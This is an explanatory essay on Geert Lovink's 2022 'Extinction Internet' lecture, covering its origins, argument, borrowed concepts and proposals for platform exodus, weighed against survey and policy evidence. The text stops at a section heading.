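# Geert Lovink's "Extinction Internet": the 2022 lecture, its argument and the responses to it

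## What was the lecture, and where did it come from?

"Extinction Internet: Our Inconvenient Truth Moment" is the inaugural lecture that the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink gave on 18 November 2022 as Professor of Art and Network Cultures at the University of Amsterdam. Lovink claims that the era in which people could imagine and build different internets has ended, and he blames a handful of company-owned services, constant surveillance and accumulating crises centred on the climate. He calls on critics, designers and users to leave those services together and build their own tools.

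The chair belongs to art history, in the Faculty of Humanities, but another institution, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, sponsors it. Lovink had by then run a small research centre there for eighteen years. Lovink (2022) thanks people at both institutions in the preface to *Extinction Internet*. He was an unusual choice for a professor. He told Lin (2023), in *Optimist by Nature, Pessimist by Design*, that he does not consider himself an academic, writes no peer-reviewed articles and drifted into higher education in his mid-forties. He prefers essays, interviews, aphorisms and memes. The lecture reflects that preference, which is one reason readers have to work to find out exactly what he is claiming.

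### From squatters' papers to net criticism

Lovink came to the internet through Amsterdam's squatters' movement and its self-published newspapers. In a July 2023 email interview, he told Carlos Scolari that he co-founded a fortnightly paper for the city's inner-city squatters in 1979. A weekly, *bluf!*, followed, and in 1983 he wrote his master's thesis about it, discussing it alongside other ways of funding alternative media. In 1987 he decided to become an independent media theorist, with no idea how to make a living from it. He was unemployed for nine years, during which he worked with free radio stations, small presses and a theory collective, Adilkno. For people in this scene, owning the printing press or the transmitter was part of their politics, which helps explain Lovink's later impatience with activists who announce their meetings on Facebook.

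In 1993 Lovink and others in Amsterdam argued over a name for a new local project that would give the public access to computer networks. Lovink recalls in *What's Social Networking Today?* (2024) that they settled on the Digital City. *The internet is headed for a point of no return* (2022), the University of Amsterdam's publicity for the lecture, wrongly describes the Digital City as a precursor to the internet. Engineers had laid the internet's technical foundations in the 1970s, and soldiers and scientists were using it through the 1980s. The Digital City was a community network that gave the public a way into it. Its founders hoped that citizens would maintain the network for citizens. "We lost that battle in spectacular fashion," Lovink said in 2022.

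A hacker-run internet provider and a festival called Next Five Minutes grew up around it, as did much of what Lovink named "tactical media", short-lived interventions that mix art with activism and old media with new. For example, a performance, a club night, street art and memes might come together once for a political purpose and then disperse.

The nettime mailing list, which started in 1994–95, gave these people somewhere to argue. The footer on its messages describes it as a list for "net criticism", and Lovink announced the published lecture there on 24 November 2022. Net criticism means criticising the internet from within. The critics use the networks, build some of their own, and judge the commercial version against what they have built. In *From data to Dada*, Józsa reports Lovink's view that independent infrastructure remains of primary importance and that criticism needs updating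 alongside it. In Eurozine's *Extinction internet*, a short version of the lecture, Lovink again pairs the two and says critique should reject and propose at once. By that standard, the lecture needs its proposals as much as its diagnosis.

After the dot-com crash, Lovink moved to Australia, took a doctorate there and returned to Amsterdam in early 2004 to start the Institute of Network Cultures. He chose to base it in a polytechnic, where he had to do without academic research grants and doctoral students but did not have to seek academic credibility. In 2011 the institute launched Unlike Us, a network that combined criticism of social media with work on alternatives to Facebook and Twitter. Public interest surged after Edward Snowden's revelations about state surveillance in 2013, and again in 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal exposed the misuse of Facebook data. In *Requiem for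 the Network*, Lovink (2020) concluded that nothing fundamental had changed either time. People knew far more about what the companies did with their data but still depended on them as much as before.

### How platforms swallowed networks

The lecture relies on a distinction between networks and platforms that everyday speech has blurred. A network, as Lovink uses the word, is a set of people or machines that connect to one another without an owner in the middle, and it lasts only as long as its members look after it. The early internet was a network of networks in this sense. During what Lovink described to Lin as its "short summer", until 1997, a person picked a user name and went online. There were no profiles, and no company stored everybody's identity in one place. A platform is a centralised, company-owned service, such as Facebook or TikTok, that users must go through to reach one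 another. The Italian theorist Tiziana Terranova (2025) argues in *Después de Internet* that the privately owned complex of platforms is no longer quite what people used to mean by "the internet".

Lovink claims that platforms absorbed the logic of networks and then killed it, and in *Requiem* he explains how. In the 1990s, people expected that a network that grew too large would fall apart and regroup into smaller, loosely joined ones. Instead, as the online population grew rapidly around the turn of the century, users flocked to the same few sites. Network scientists described this pattern as a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with *k* links falls off roughly as a power of *k*. Most nodes have very few links, a handful have a great many, and there is no typical size at which growth should stop. Silicon Valley companies then grew by using people's existing ties. They copied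 users' address books, mapped who knew whom, and rearranged the result around individual profiles, each with its "friends" and followers. Groups with a shared purpose had no obvious place in this arrangement.

The mathematics explains less of this than Lovink suggests. A power law describes how links are distributed, but not who owns the most connected node. Wikipedia, for example, is an enormous hub run by a charity. Explaining the move from hubs to monopolies also requires money, and Lovink does include the venture capitalists who quietly financed it.

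"Killed" also needs qualifying, since Lovink himself writes that the network has become the content of the platform. A platform's owners need active ties among users, because a service full of inactive accounts is worthless. Some of the friends he consulted for the essay were less ready to declare networks dead. Terranova answered that networks still organise contemporary societies, though their hopeful time has passed. The researcher Niels ten Oever thought they were thriving underground. The most defensible reading is that the habit of organising through networks run by their own members has died.

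Lovink's best evidence for that is his remark to Scolari that Google treats people as spammers if they run an independent email list that includes Gmail addresses. This is one list owner's complaint, not a measurement, but it shows how one company can decide whether mail arrives even though the email protocol is as open as ever and anyone can set up a server.

### From "network extinction" to "Extinction Internet"

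Lovink opens *Requiem* by announcing an "age of network extinction". He wrote it in August 2019 for *The Eternal Network*, a book that came out at the Transmediale festival in Berlin the following January. The lecture's key word, "extinction", is already there, but in 2019 Lovink still hoped that networks could create new beginnings, an idea he takes from Hannah Arendt, and so lure people away from "collapsology", the study of how industrial civilisation might collapse. He and the theorist Ned Rossiter had worked since 2005 on their own remedy, organized networks, which are small groups with strong ties and lasting commitments. By the end of 2022 he was recommending collapsology. He told Sbordoni (2022), in *Interview with Geert Lovink by Alessandro Sbordoni*, that we have to study the crisis, though he wondered whether doing so would lead to liberation or to our own breakdown.

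The lecture's climate theme came from "Extinction Bauhaus", a short essay on art and design education in the age of climate collapse that Lovink posted in December 2020. The essay grew out of conversations with Athina Karatzogianni, who studies strategy debates inside the protest movement Extinction Rebellion, and Georgiana Cojocaru, a fellow at his institute. Lovink says in the preface that the lecture builds directly on these exchanges. Sbordoni quotes a line in which Lovink suggests that the arts can contribute to society's challenges as a "problem accelerator", which reads like a jab at the usual talk of creative problem-solving. Sbordoni also traces to this essay the premise that connects the internet with Extinction Rebellion, which is that there is no real difference between the digital and the analogue. If that is right, the troubles of the internet and of the climate affect the same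 world and the same people.

Unlike the lecture, Lovink's books of the period, *Sad by Design* (2019) and *Stuck on the Platform* (2022), focus on the mental states of internet users. The second ends with a plan for leaving the platforms. In the preface to the lecture, Lovink gives two reasons for going further: the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the mounting climate crisis. He also says he is building on the work of the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler and the Italian theorist Franco Berardi.

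Lovink seems to have changed his mind quickly. According to the university's interview, he had always worked from the belief that the internet was broken but fixable, until the six months before the lecture, when he began to doubt that it could be fixed. That account is a little too neat, since he was writing a requiem for networks three years earlier. Still, the subtitle of *Stuck on the Platform* is *Reclaiming the Internet*, so at the start of 2022 he presumably thought some of the internet could be reclaimed. By the following summer he was telling Scolari that all his writings had been "too soft".

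### An earlier end of the internet

Lovink acknowledges that he was not the first to announce the end of the internet. In a note to the Eurozine essay, he points to the French-language author Boris Beaude. Beaude (2014) begins *The Ends of the Internet* by remarking that the internet is scarcely thirty years old and already "on the verge of disappearing". Lovink's institute published the English translation in June 2016, in a series he co-edited.

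His argument is about space. The internet's pioneers wanted to make distance irrelevant, but governments still draw their legitimacy from territories, and societies disagree about privacy, property and speech. States and companies therefore try to make the network follow their own rules, and it may break up into national intranets, an outcome Beaude thinks a country like Iran would welcome. He also lists what is already being lost: surveillance is displacing free expression, companies are replacing open standards with proprietary ones, and a few hubs carry most of the traffic of a supposedly decentralised system.

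Lovink remarks that, eight years later, these tendencies count as historical facts. He rightly credits Beaude with spotting them, but they mean different things by an end. Beaude forecasts that conflicting claims will destroy the one global Internet unless societies agree on rules for sharing it. An observer could check, at least roughly, whether that has happened. For Lovink, the end has already begun, and it concerns what people are able to imagine.

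### The inconvenient truth

The subtitle alludes to *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film in which the former US vice-president Al Gore lectures on global warming. Lovink comes closest to explaining the allusion in his conversation with Sbordoni, where he says that power over the internet became concentrated in companies and states, but "similar to climate change, all the warnings fell on deaf ears". The Eurozine essay includes a similar passage by the philosophers Pieter Lemmens and Yuk Hui, about a truth so appalling that virtually everyone prefers not to look at it. The inconvenient truth is probably one that people have already heard but do not act on.

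In the university's interview, Lovink draws another parallel with climate action, saying that solar panels on private roofs are no longer enough, so people have begun to mobilise en masse. The comparison makes the internet critics' case look somewhat stronger than it is, because Gore could show doubters decades of temperature and carbon dioxide records, while Lovink has no comparable data.

### Three texts under one name

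Quotations from Lovink on "Extinction Internet" can come from three different texts, so it helps to check the source. The lecture itself, Lovink's *Extinction internet* (2022), is a 74-page publication of the Institute of Network Cultures. The magazine Eurozine published a much shorter essay with the same title on 14 December 2022 and refers readers to the longer version. The third text is the university's press interview, written by Lisette Wagener and dated 17 November, the day before Lovink spoke.

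The interview is the plainest of the three and contains the boldest predictions. Lovink says that sharing opinions online will have such serious consequences that people will turn away from the internet. He sees a real possibility that people will one day be denied a mortgage, an insurance policy or the freedom to travel because of their online traces. He also says that climate emergencies may cut off both electricity and the internet, and that someone like Elon Musk will then offer an expensive satellite connection.

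In the Eurozine essay, Lovink writes that what is at stake is "the collapse of collective imagination". By extinction he does not mean blackouts or an overnight collapse, and he says his thesis would not be false if no such collapse came. This is compatible with the predictions in his interview, but those could prove wrong in a way that the thesis could not, and the interview spread more widely. Futurism's *It's clearly already broken* took its headline and quotations from the university's release, so it presented Lovink as predicting a point of no return.

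## What does Lovink say is ending, and why?

Lovink uses "Extinction Internet" to make three claims. The main one, in both the lecture and the Eurozine essay, is that people can no longer collectively imagine an internet arranged differently. In the press interview that the University of Amsterdam published, he also predicts that users will turn away from the internet once the consequences of speaking online become too serious, and warns that climate emergencies and geopolitical conflict may cut off access to it.

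Some of these claims could be true while others are false. People could go on scrolling for decades over reliable connections without imagining an alternative, and then only the claim about imagination would be true. A long blackout might prompt neighbours to build their own networks, in which case access would fail but imagination would revive. Even a mass departure would count against the main thesis if people left for something they had built themselves.

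News coverage blurred the difference. The university's release describes a future in which the internet "(partially)" disappears. Deutsche Welle's Spanish-language report dropped the qualifier and said Lovink foresaw internet service disappearing.

### The argument in steps

Lovink never sets out the case for his main thesis in order. Pieced together from the Eurozine essay, it goes roughly like this:

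1. The early internet was open to redesign. Users could also be programmers, and they showed that different technical arrangements were possible.
2. Platforms closed that opening and with it people's sense that things could be otherwise. They also made use habitual, so that people swipe and scroll without deciding to.
3. Dependence on platforms now belongs to a "stack of crises", along with climate, war, energy and inequality, and these crises make one another worse.
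4. Reform within the platforms is therefore no longer enough.

The conclusion is the weakest part of Lovink's argument. He supports it by saying that neither "ethical AI" nor "good data" will deliver social justice, end racial capitalism or prevent a climate catastrophe. That is surely right, but it is an odd test of reform, because nobody expected better data practices to stop global warming. Leaving Facebook won't stop it either, and nearly everything Lovink himself proposes would fail the same test.

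A fairer test would be whether reform can make users less dependent on the companies, and Lovink says little about that. The European Union's Digital Markets Act entered into force on 1 November 2022, less than three weeks before the lecture. It obliges the largest messaging services to let smaller ones connect to them on request. It may not work, but it uses law to reduce users' dependence, so an argument against voluntary ethics codes doesn't apply to it.

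Lovink used to be less sure that platforms were to blame for the closure. In *Requiem*, he wondered, without deciding, whether the network's open, informal character had killed it or whether people lacked the collective will to do much more than feed on clickbait. If the will went first, people could leave the platforms and still have no project to pursue together. In *Platforms, Networks and the Networked Psyche*, the announcement for a September 2021 talk, Lovink (2021) was still asking why European alternatives were so hard to imagine. By the following year, he was treating that failure of imagination as what was ending the internet.

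### What the borrowed ideas add

The **Entropocene** is Bernard Stiegler's name for the present age, a pun on "Anthropocene". He defines it by a massive increase in entropy of every kind: physical, biological and informational. In physics, entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for doing work. Stiegler extends the word to the loss of species and the shrinking variety of what people read and think. Lovink uses the idea to connect the climate with the internet. He writes that the biosphere and the "infosphere" are both losing diversity and becoming fragile as a result.

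The usual measure of informational entropy, however, falls as variety is lost. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, defined it as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of messages of type *i*. A feed that gives equal space to four topics has an entropy of 2 bits. If one topic then takes 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Ecologists use the same formula as an index of biodiversity, so a depleted forest has also lost entropy by this measure.

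Stiegler has a reasonable defence, since he cares more about organisation than the variety of signals. Living things and bodies of knowledge maintain intricate structures that would otherwise run down, and he worries that people are no longer maintaining them. But that makes the Entropocene an analogy, which is no reason to think that social media feeds and forests are declining from the same cause, or that a remedy for one would help the other.

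Lovink mentions two terms from the British critic Mark Fisher. Fisher coined "depressive hedonia" for a condition he saw in his students. Depression usually takes away the capacity for pleasure, but these students seemed unable to do anything except pursue it. The other term, "reflexive impotence", is probably more useful here. People who suffer from it know that things are bad but believe they can do nothing about it, so they don't try, and nothing changes, which confirms the belief. This would explain how a society could lose its imagination without anyone forbidding anything. Lovink adds solastalgia, the distress people feel when the environment around their home changes for the worse.

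Franco Berardi divides the history of the unconscious into three stages. Lovink associates the first, which gave rise to psychoanalysis, with denial and sublimation. In the second, Jacques Lacan and, even more, Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari treated the unconscious as a factory that produces desires, and the typical problem was too much expression. Berardi thinks the mind is now saturated. His third unconscious belongs to a world preoccupied with extinction, anxiety and degrowth, and he wants psychoanalysis to start from chaos and exhaustion.

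This gives Lovink an explanation for why thirty years of net criticism changed so little. Exhausted users may already know what is wrong but have no energy to act, whereas critics assumed they lacked information. His examples of exhaustion are physical, such as tired eyes and fingers after another Zoom session.

He then goes much further and describes the user as a "zombie", mindlessly scrolling and "no longer aware of their own activity". Survey evidence doesn't support that. In *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a report from the British communications regulator Ofcom, 67 per cent of UK adults say they sometimes spend too long on their devices, and 40 per cent say this happens on most days. Some people in Ofcom's small interview study set time limits, delete apps or leave the phone at home when they go out. Many people are therefore aware of the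 habit, and some are trying to control it. An organiser would find them easier to recruit than the users Lovink describes, because they have already noticed the problem.

Engineers describe networked computing as a stack of layers, from cables at the bottom to applications at the top, each using the services of the one below. The design theorist Benjamin Bratton turned this into a theory of political power. In *The Black Stack*, published in e-flux, he argues that states once divided the world horizontally, into territories, and that planetary computing adds a vertical division. His six layers are Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User. A company can hold power in one layer across many countries without governing any of them.

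Lovink had already applied the phrase "stack of crises" to the pandemic period in the 2021 announcement. He calls it a "perverted form" of Bratton's concept, and also talks of a stack of prices and a stack of racism. The phrase is a useful reminder that someone facing an energy bill, a rent increase and a flood may not see platform dependence as their most urgent problem.

The idea of a stack of crises is less useful as an explanation. A technical stack has an order, and an engineer can replace one layer without changing the others as long as the connections between them stay the same. Lovink never says which crisis rests on which. War raises energy prices and drought can worsen a war, so the influences run in both directions and "tangle" would be more accurate. To show that platform dependence belongs in the tangle, he would have to trace how it worsens the other crises, and he concedes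 that the internet's carbon footprint, use of rare earths and electronic waste need more work.

He also hasn't given up the technical version. In his 2020 essay *Principles of Stacktivism*, he called for a "public stack" to rebuild the internet as decentralised public infrastructure. When Sbordoni (2023) asked him about the link with Extinction Rebellion in *The End of the Internet*, Lovink answered that neither Bratton's stack nor the engineers' is much use today. But the Eurozine essay, published only weeks earlier, organises his programme for activists by technical layers. The most likely explanation is that he finds the layers useful for planning what to build but inadequate for describing what has gone wrong.

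### Was the early internet really open?

Sbordoni gently raised the suspicion that Lovink misses his youth by asking what he thought of "network nostalgia". Lovink replied that people who miss the internet communities of the 1990s are missing something that really existed: "These communities were not phantoms." He distinguished this from nostalgia for old software and services, such as MySpace, Tumblr and the blogs that readers once followed through RSS feeds.

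The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the openness was a myth, because the Digital City had residents and people did run their own lists and servers. It is a weaker answer to the objection that very few people could join in. In 1995 well under one per cent of the world's population was online, and those who were tended to be educated and to live in rich countries. They could redesign things partly because the network was small and few businesses yet had money at stake in keeping it as it was. So "collective imagination" has to mean the imagination of a fairly small group. Its decline would still be a loss, but most of today's internet users were never part of that group.

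Younger users' nostalgia also complicates Lovink's argument. MySpace and Tumblr were company-owned platforms, yet their former users remember them as places to experiment, with some reason, since both let people edit the code of their own pages. A platform can apparently leave its users considerable freedom. Perhaps only a particular kind of platform took that freedom away, the kind with uniform profiles and a feed that the company controls. If so, reform from within has better prospects than Lovink allows.

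Almost three years before the lecture, Kristoffer Gansing, then artistic director of the Transmediale festival, raised a different difficulty when he wrote that the internet "has already ended many times". The remark opens *The Eternal Network*, the book in which Lovink's requiem appeared. In 2014, after Snowden's leaks, the festival had announced that the revolution was over and welcomed visitors to "the afterglow". A year later the art journal e-flux published the anthology *The Internet Does Not Exist*, in which the artist Hito Steyerl asked whether the internet was dead. In *The Never-ending Network*, an essay in *The Eternal Network*, Apprich (2020) argues that platforms profit from endless repetition with small differences, but that this repetition also leaves room for networks without a fixed end and for a new politics.

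Gansing's remark was only about "network idealism", the belief that networks are a good way to organise society, and not about the networks themselves. That limit doesn't help Lovink much, because he also says that an ideal has died. If critics had already declared the same ideal dead in 2014, 2015 and 2020, readers can fairly ask what was left of it in 2022. Lovink could answer that this was one long decline and that each critic reported a stage of it. That is plausible, and it fits his complaint about the internet's "Lost Decade", but it makes "extinction" a misleading word, because extinction happens only once.

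### What could show that he is wrong?

Lovink rules out an overnight collapse of the internet as a test of his claim. He points out that small stoppages are already routine, caused by power rationing, paywalls, censorship and failed software patches. That is fair, since a claim about imagination doesn't predict a blackout, but he offers no other test.

Lovink's thesis can't be literally true, because he imagines other internets throughout the text and lists tools other people have imagined and built, including Signal, Mastodon and OpenStreetMap. "The list is growing," he adds. He thinks the technical side is minor compared with climate disaster and inequality, because programmers can rewrite code and engineers can reroute cables. He thinks the hard question is social. He says activists would have answered it with autonomous movements forty years ago, then with tactical media, then with social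 networks, and a decade ago with the platform, but he gives no answer for the 2020s.

A narrower version of Lovink's thesis survives, which is that no group large enough to affect what gets built now shares a picture of a different internet. Finding such a group would count against him. Surveys could also help test the claim by asking people to describe an internet they would prefer and counting how many can. The closest evidence in Ofcom's figures is that the share of people exploring new websites fell from 70 to 56 per cent between 2024 and 2025. This is a weak sign of narrowing horizons, because Ofcom changed its method between the two surveys and treats the trend as only indicative.

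Lovink's thesis is worded more strongly on the back cover of the printed lecture than in the Eurozine essay. The back cover describes the end of an era of possibilities "when adaptation is no longer an option", while in the essay adaptation "no longer *feels* like an option". The first is a claim about the world and would need evidence that every form of adjustment has failed. The second describes a mood. It is easier to believe and fits a thesis about imagination better, since people can feel trapped when they aren't. But if people only feel trapped, then reform, which Lovink dismisses, might be a way out.

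### Are people turning away?

So far, internet users are not leaving. ITU (2026), the United Nations telecommunications agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet, up from a revised 6.1 billion in 2025. ITU's *Year in review 2025* (2025) put the 2024 total at 5.8 billion. ITU keeps revising these numbers, so the size of each annual increase is uncertain, but the total is clearly rising.

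A global total could hide a decline in rich countries if enough people joined elsewhere. There is little sign of such a decline in Britain, where Ofcom found that 89 per cent of adult internet users are on at least one social media platform, rising to 97 per cent of those aged 16 to 34.

People do seem to be posting less, though. In Ofcom's survey from autumn 2025, 49 per cent of adult social media users actively posted, shared or commented, down from 61 per cent in 2024. The share who worried that their posts might cause them problems in future rose from 43 to 49 per cent. Ofcom's caution about its changed method applies here too, but its interviews suggest the same trend. Some participants have stopped posting, and others prefer posts that disappear after a while. In Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025), only 35 per cent of adults felt they could share opinions more easily online than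 offline, and the share who felt freer to be themselves online fell from 30 to 25 per cent in a year.

Lovink deserves some credit for saying in 2022 that there were already signs of people posting their opinions less, and he named fear of the consequences as the reason. Ofcom's figures are consistent with that reason but don't establish it. People may also post less because feeds now show them more video from strangers and less from friends, or because they have moved their conversations to private groups. Lovink wrote in 2024 that networks survive as optional, temporary group chats. He was wrong, at least so far, to expect that frightened users would shun the technology, since they have mostly stayed to watch.

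### China, visas and mortgages

Lovink told the university that in China "you can't board a train if you have a 'wrong' opinion", which is inaccurate as a general description. Chinese courts blacklist people who have not complied with judgments, typically by failing to pay a debt, and bar them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Separate rules from 2018 let the railways ban passengers for offences such as smoking on high-speed trains or reselling tickets.

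Opinions can still lead to a ban indirectly. The journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case over something he had published, disputed with the court how much he owed, and then found he could not buy plane tickets. A case from June 2022 would have been a better example for Lovink. Officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than a thousand bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The officials used a digital system to control people's movement for political reasons, although they were reacting to a protest and not an online opinion. The authorities later punished the officials.

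His American example was nearly right, and later policy has strengthened it. Since 2019 the State Department has required most visa applicants to list the usernames they used on specified social media platforms in the previous five years. In June 2025 it also told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public.

Lovink bases his warning about mortgages, insurance and travel in western Europe on these cases, but he gives no example of a lender or insurer there penalising anyone for online activity. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring systems that penalise people for behaviour in an unrelated context. The ban could fail, and it doesn't cover ordinary credit checks, but people who had lost all power to shape technology could not have made such a public decision.

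### Energy, access and Zeewolde

Lovink begins his warning about access by comparing the internet with gas. A year earlier, he said, nobody in the Netherlands could imagine being without gas, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. People could also find themselves without electricity, and therefore without the internet. Power cuts do disrupt internet access. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, internet traffic in both countries fell sharply. But the cause was a failure to control the grid's voltage, not a climate disaster, and power was back within about a day. Outages like this show that access is fragile, but not that it is in lasting decline.

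There is stronger evidence for influence in the other direction, from computing to energy. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. The worldwide share is modest, but the burden is concentrated in particular places. The University of Amsterdam's announcement of a talk by the media scholar Fieke Jansen, *The State of the Internet 2026 with Fieke Jansen* (2026), describes large data centres straining the power grid and water supply while residents' energy bills rise. This gives the "stack of crises" a concrete link between digital services and the energy crisis, which Lovink's own text lacks. The link isn't specific to social media, since data centres also run banking, business software and, increasingly, AI.

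Lovink's example of resistance is Zeewolde, a Dutch municipality where Meta, Facebook's parent company, planned an enormous data centre. He calls the plan's rejection a possible turning point and says that residents rightly asked why their green energy should power Facebook. The municipal council had at first approved the plan, in December 2021, but opponents won the local elections in March 2022, and the Dutch Senate urged the government not to cooperate for the time being. Meta paused the project, then abandoned it in July.

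Residents of a small town pictured a future without the data centre and voted for that future, and one of the world's largest platform companies withdrew. This is the most awkward case for Lovink's main thesis, and he brought it up himself. Judging by electricity projections, it wasn't a turning point for the industry.

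## What does he ask critics, designers and users to do?

For five years before the lecture, Lovink wrote about how the internet affects people's moods. He assumed that understanding the misery was a first step to ending it, and told Sbordoni that psychoanalysis and Marxism share this principle. By late 2022 he had lost confidence in it. In the Eurozine essay, he writes that he "had to learn the hard way" that neither net criticism nor a collective psychoanalysis of the online self brings change on its own.

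Lovink calls the internet a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both poison and cure that he takes from Jacques Derrida and Stiegler. The harm and the benefit of a pharmakon come from the same property. For example, a group chat that lets neighbours organise within an hour also keeps them awake at night. Lovink proposes diagnosis, then "restorative care". Nobody can remove the poison and keep everything else, so care has to mean changing how people build and use the technology.

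Lovink was too hopeful when he told Sbordoni that recognising a problem already brings its solution into view. Doctors often identify a disease decades before anyone finds a treatment, and Lovink had been diagnosing this problem for most of his career. He moves quickly through his proposals, some only a phrase long, and rarely says who would carry them out.

### Why not improve the platforms?

Lovink asserts, more than he argues, that "ethical AI" and "good data" won't bring justice or prevent a climate disaster. In the Eurozine essay, he introduces the claim with "it is clear that" and moves on to cryptocurrency in the next sentence.

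Elsewhere, in *Principles of Stacktivism*, he refers to an "ethics-without-consequences industry". In *Extinction Internet Interview with Geert Lovink by Carlos Scolari* (Scolari, 2023), he said that AI distracts people from the question of who owns the platforms. Together, these remarks suggest an argument, which would be that a code of ethics changes how carefully a company handles data, but not who owns the data, the servers and the profits. A bank could remove every trace of racial bias from its credit model, and its customers would still have no say in how it lends. A cleaner dataset also doesn't reduce the electricity that a data centre uses. This is a reasonable case for changing ownership as well, but not for rejecting the reforms, because some people whom the old model would have turned down would now get a loan.

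### Breaking habits

Disautomatization is Stiegler's term for breaking automatic habits and systems so that people can think and decide again. In the line Lovink quotes, Stiegler wants to put automatisms "at the service of" disautomatization rather than abolish them. A pianist, for example, practises until she can play the notes without thinking, and can then improvise. A phone equivalent might be a feed that stops once the reader has seen everything new, so that she has to decide what to do next.

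Lovink's examples are more drastic and include dismantling data centres, rerouting fibre-optic cables and retiring the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. These measures would clearly stop machines from doing things, but it is less clear how they would leave anyone better able to decide.

His call for data prevention, "not just protection", is more practical. Data protection law largely governs what companies do with personal data after collecting it, while Lovink wants designers to build apps that never collect it. The messaging service Signal already works roughly this way. When a US grand jury demanded users' records in 2016, Signal could provide only the times an account was created and last connected, because it kept almost nothing else. Lovink overstates the contrast with protection, since EU law already requires companies to collect no more data than they need. But that requirement depends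 on enforcement, while an app that never collects personal data leaves the company with none to leak or sell.

Lovink's most quotable proposal, the "strike on optimization", is also his least developed. He tells people to stop making "improvements" and wants schools to teach "problem design", but he gives no example in the Eurozine essay. One might be a town that keeps a bridge keeper on site instead of operating the bridge remotely. The town would pay more in wages but could still open the bridge when the connection failed, a trade many engineers would accept as redundancy.

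A strike also needs strikers with something to withhold, and Lovink doesn't say who they are. In June 2023, volunteer moderators closed thousands of Reddit forums to protest against new charges for outside apps. Reddit kept the charges and threatened to replace moderators who stayed out. Google's employees had more success in 2018, when thousands signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Skilled engineers are expensive to replace. Lovink is mainly addressing artists and designers, whom he describes as precarious workers, and they have much less leverage.

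### Leaving together

In *Stuck on the Platform*, Lovink set out a plan for a platform exodus, an organised, collective departure from the dominant platforms. According to the summary published by InCom-UAB, a communication research institute in Barcelona, he combines the exodus with campaigns to break up monopolies, rebuild the internet as public infrastructure and remove certain corporations from internet governance. Users can start an exodus themselves, but the campaigns' goals need governments, so Lovink depends on reform more than his dismissal of it suggests.

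People have to leave together because each of them stays because the others are there. Someone who deletes Facebook alone loses touch with the other parents at school and barely changes Facebook's total of billions of users. Halpin and Lovink (2022) recall in *Another Social Network is Possible!* that some of their circle were among 50,000 people who left in protest in 2010. Facebook had about 500 million users at the time, so roughly one in ten thousand left.

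Lovink has since become gloomier about whether people will leave the platforms. In November 2025 he told de Angelis (2026), in *Interview with Geert Lovink about Platform Brutality*, that people will leave only together and only "during a period of shock", and that there is still no effective strategy for getting billions of them to go. He dismisses individual remedies such as offline weekends and apps that block other apps, which he says made no noticeable difference. He would rather people treated apps as tools to pick up for a task and then put aside.

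They also need alternatives to move to, and Lovink calls the work of building them stacktivism. Each technical layer depends on the ones below, so an app built with good intentions offers only a partial escape if it runs on Amazon's servers. Lovink's list runs from public repositories and decentralised infrastructure, through free operating systems and interfaces that don't manipulate people, to forums where users can deliberate and decide.

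In *Principles of Stacktivism*, Niels ten Oever describes the engineers' stack as a story that kept people working in isolation on their own layer, and stacktivism as collaboration across layers. In the same essay, the French researcher Francesca Musiani warns that people too readily assume decentralised protocols will produce decentralised power. Lovink's complaint about Gmail and independent email lists supports her warning.

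### Groups instead of profiles

Lovink and Ned Rossiter propose small, close-knit "organized networks" for the social side of the stack. In *Organization After Social Media*, they present these as an alternative to political parties, trade unions and NGOs. In *Organized Networks*, Lovink and Rossiter (2013) call for software designed around tasks and out of public view. A network that grows too big should "fork", or split into separate networks, and software should help members close conversations and delete the group when the work is done.

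They admit that the model runs into trouble with thousands of users. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 relationships to keep up and 150 people have 11,175. Nobody can keep strong ties with everyone in a group that large. Lovink concedes in the Eurozine essay that organized networks "remain a promise", and by 2024 he was calling the concept a message in a bottle for better times.

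The most concrete version is one that Stiegler tried to build. Lovink and Harry Halpin, a computer scientist who worked with Stiegler, describe the attempt in their essay, written in late 2021 for a memorial volume. They trace the trouble with social media to the individual profile. Indymedia, which activists set up to cover the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, gathered everyone's updates into one collective timeline. The commercial site SixDegrees attached updates to individuals, as Facebook later did. Stiegler thought young people came to these sites looking for *philia*, a bond of friendship and solidarity. He and his circle wanted to organise networks around shared projects.

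At IRI, Stiegler's research institute in Paris, Halpin led the design of a prototype alternative to Facebook, based on Crabgrass, free software from the anarchist collective Riseup. Crabgrass let small, invitation-only groups share a single timeline and work together with wikis, forums and shared files, but all the groups had to be on one server. The team used XMPP, an open messaging standard, to let groups on different servers share, edit and tag one another's texts and videos. According to IRI, the Office of Naval Research Global, an arm of the US Navy, funded the work. The early internet also had military funding.

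Halpin and Lovink give several reasons why the project stalled. Stiegler lacked steady funding to hire programmers who could make it as easy to use as Silicon Valley's products. Halpin had also started work on shared protocols at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. He stepped down after the consortium backed copy-protection technology, and the remaining work turned into arguments over data formats. They also conclude that Stiegler came too early, because a digital network can't replace a human one.

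Some of the work survived. The consortium's social standards helped form the basis of the Fediverse, a network of independently run servers that exchange posts. Halpin and Stiegler also started a European project to standardise encryption for group conversations, and Google and Facebook then planned to use the standard. Neither result is quite what Stiegler wanted. Mastodon, the Fediverse's best-known software, still gives each user a profile and followers, so the decentralised servers spread further than the group-based design. The encryption standard is designed for groups, but platforms can adopt it without changing who owns them.

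Lovink (2023) sent the essay to nettime on New Year's Day and wrote that looking back at a lost decade of alternatives was "frightening and depressing". It reached one organisation that was looking for ideas, The Thing, an art network planning to overhaul itself. In *Another social network is possible*, Wolfgang recommended the essay to the network's mailing list, provided readers could ignore the "fancy pants neologisms".

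### Paying for it, and imagining it

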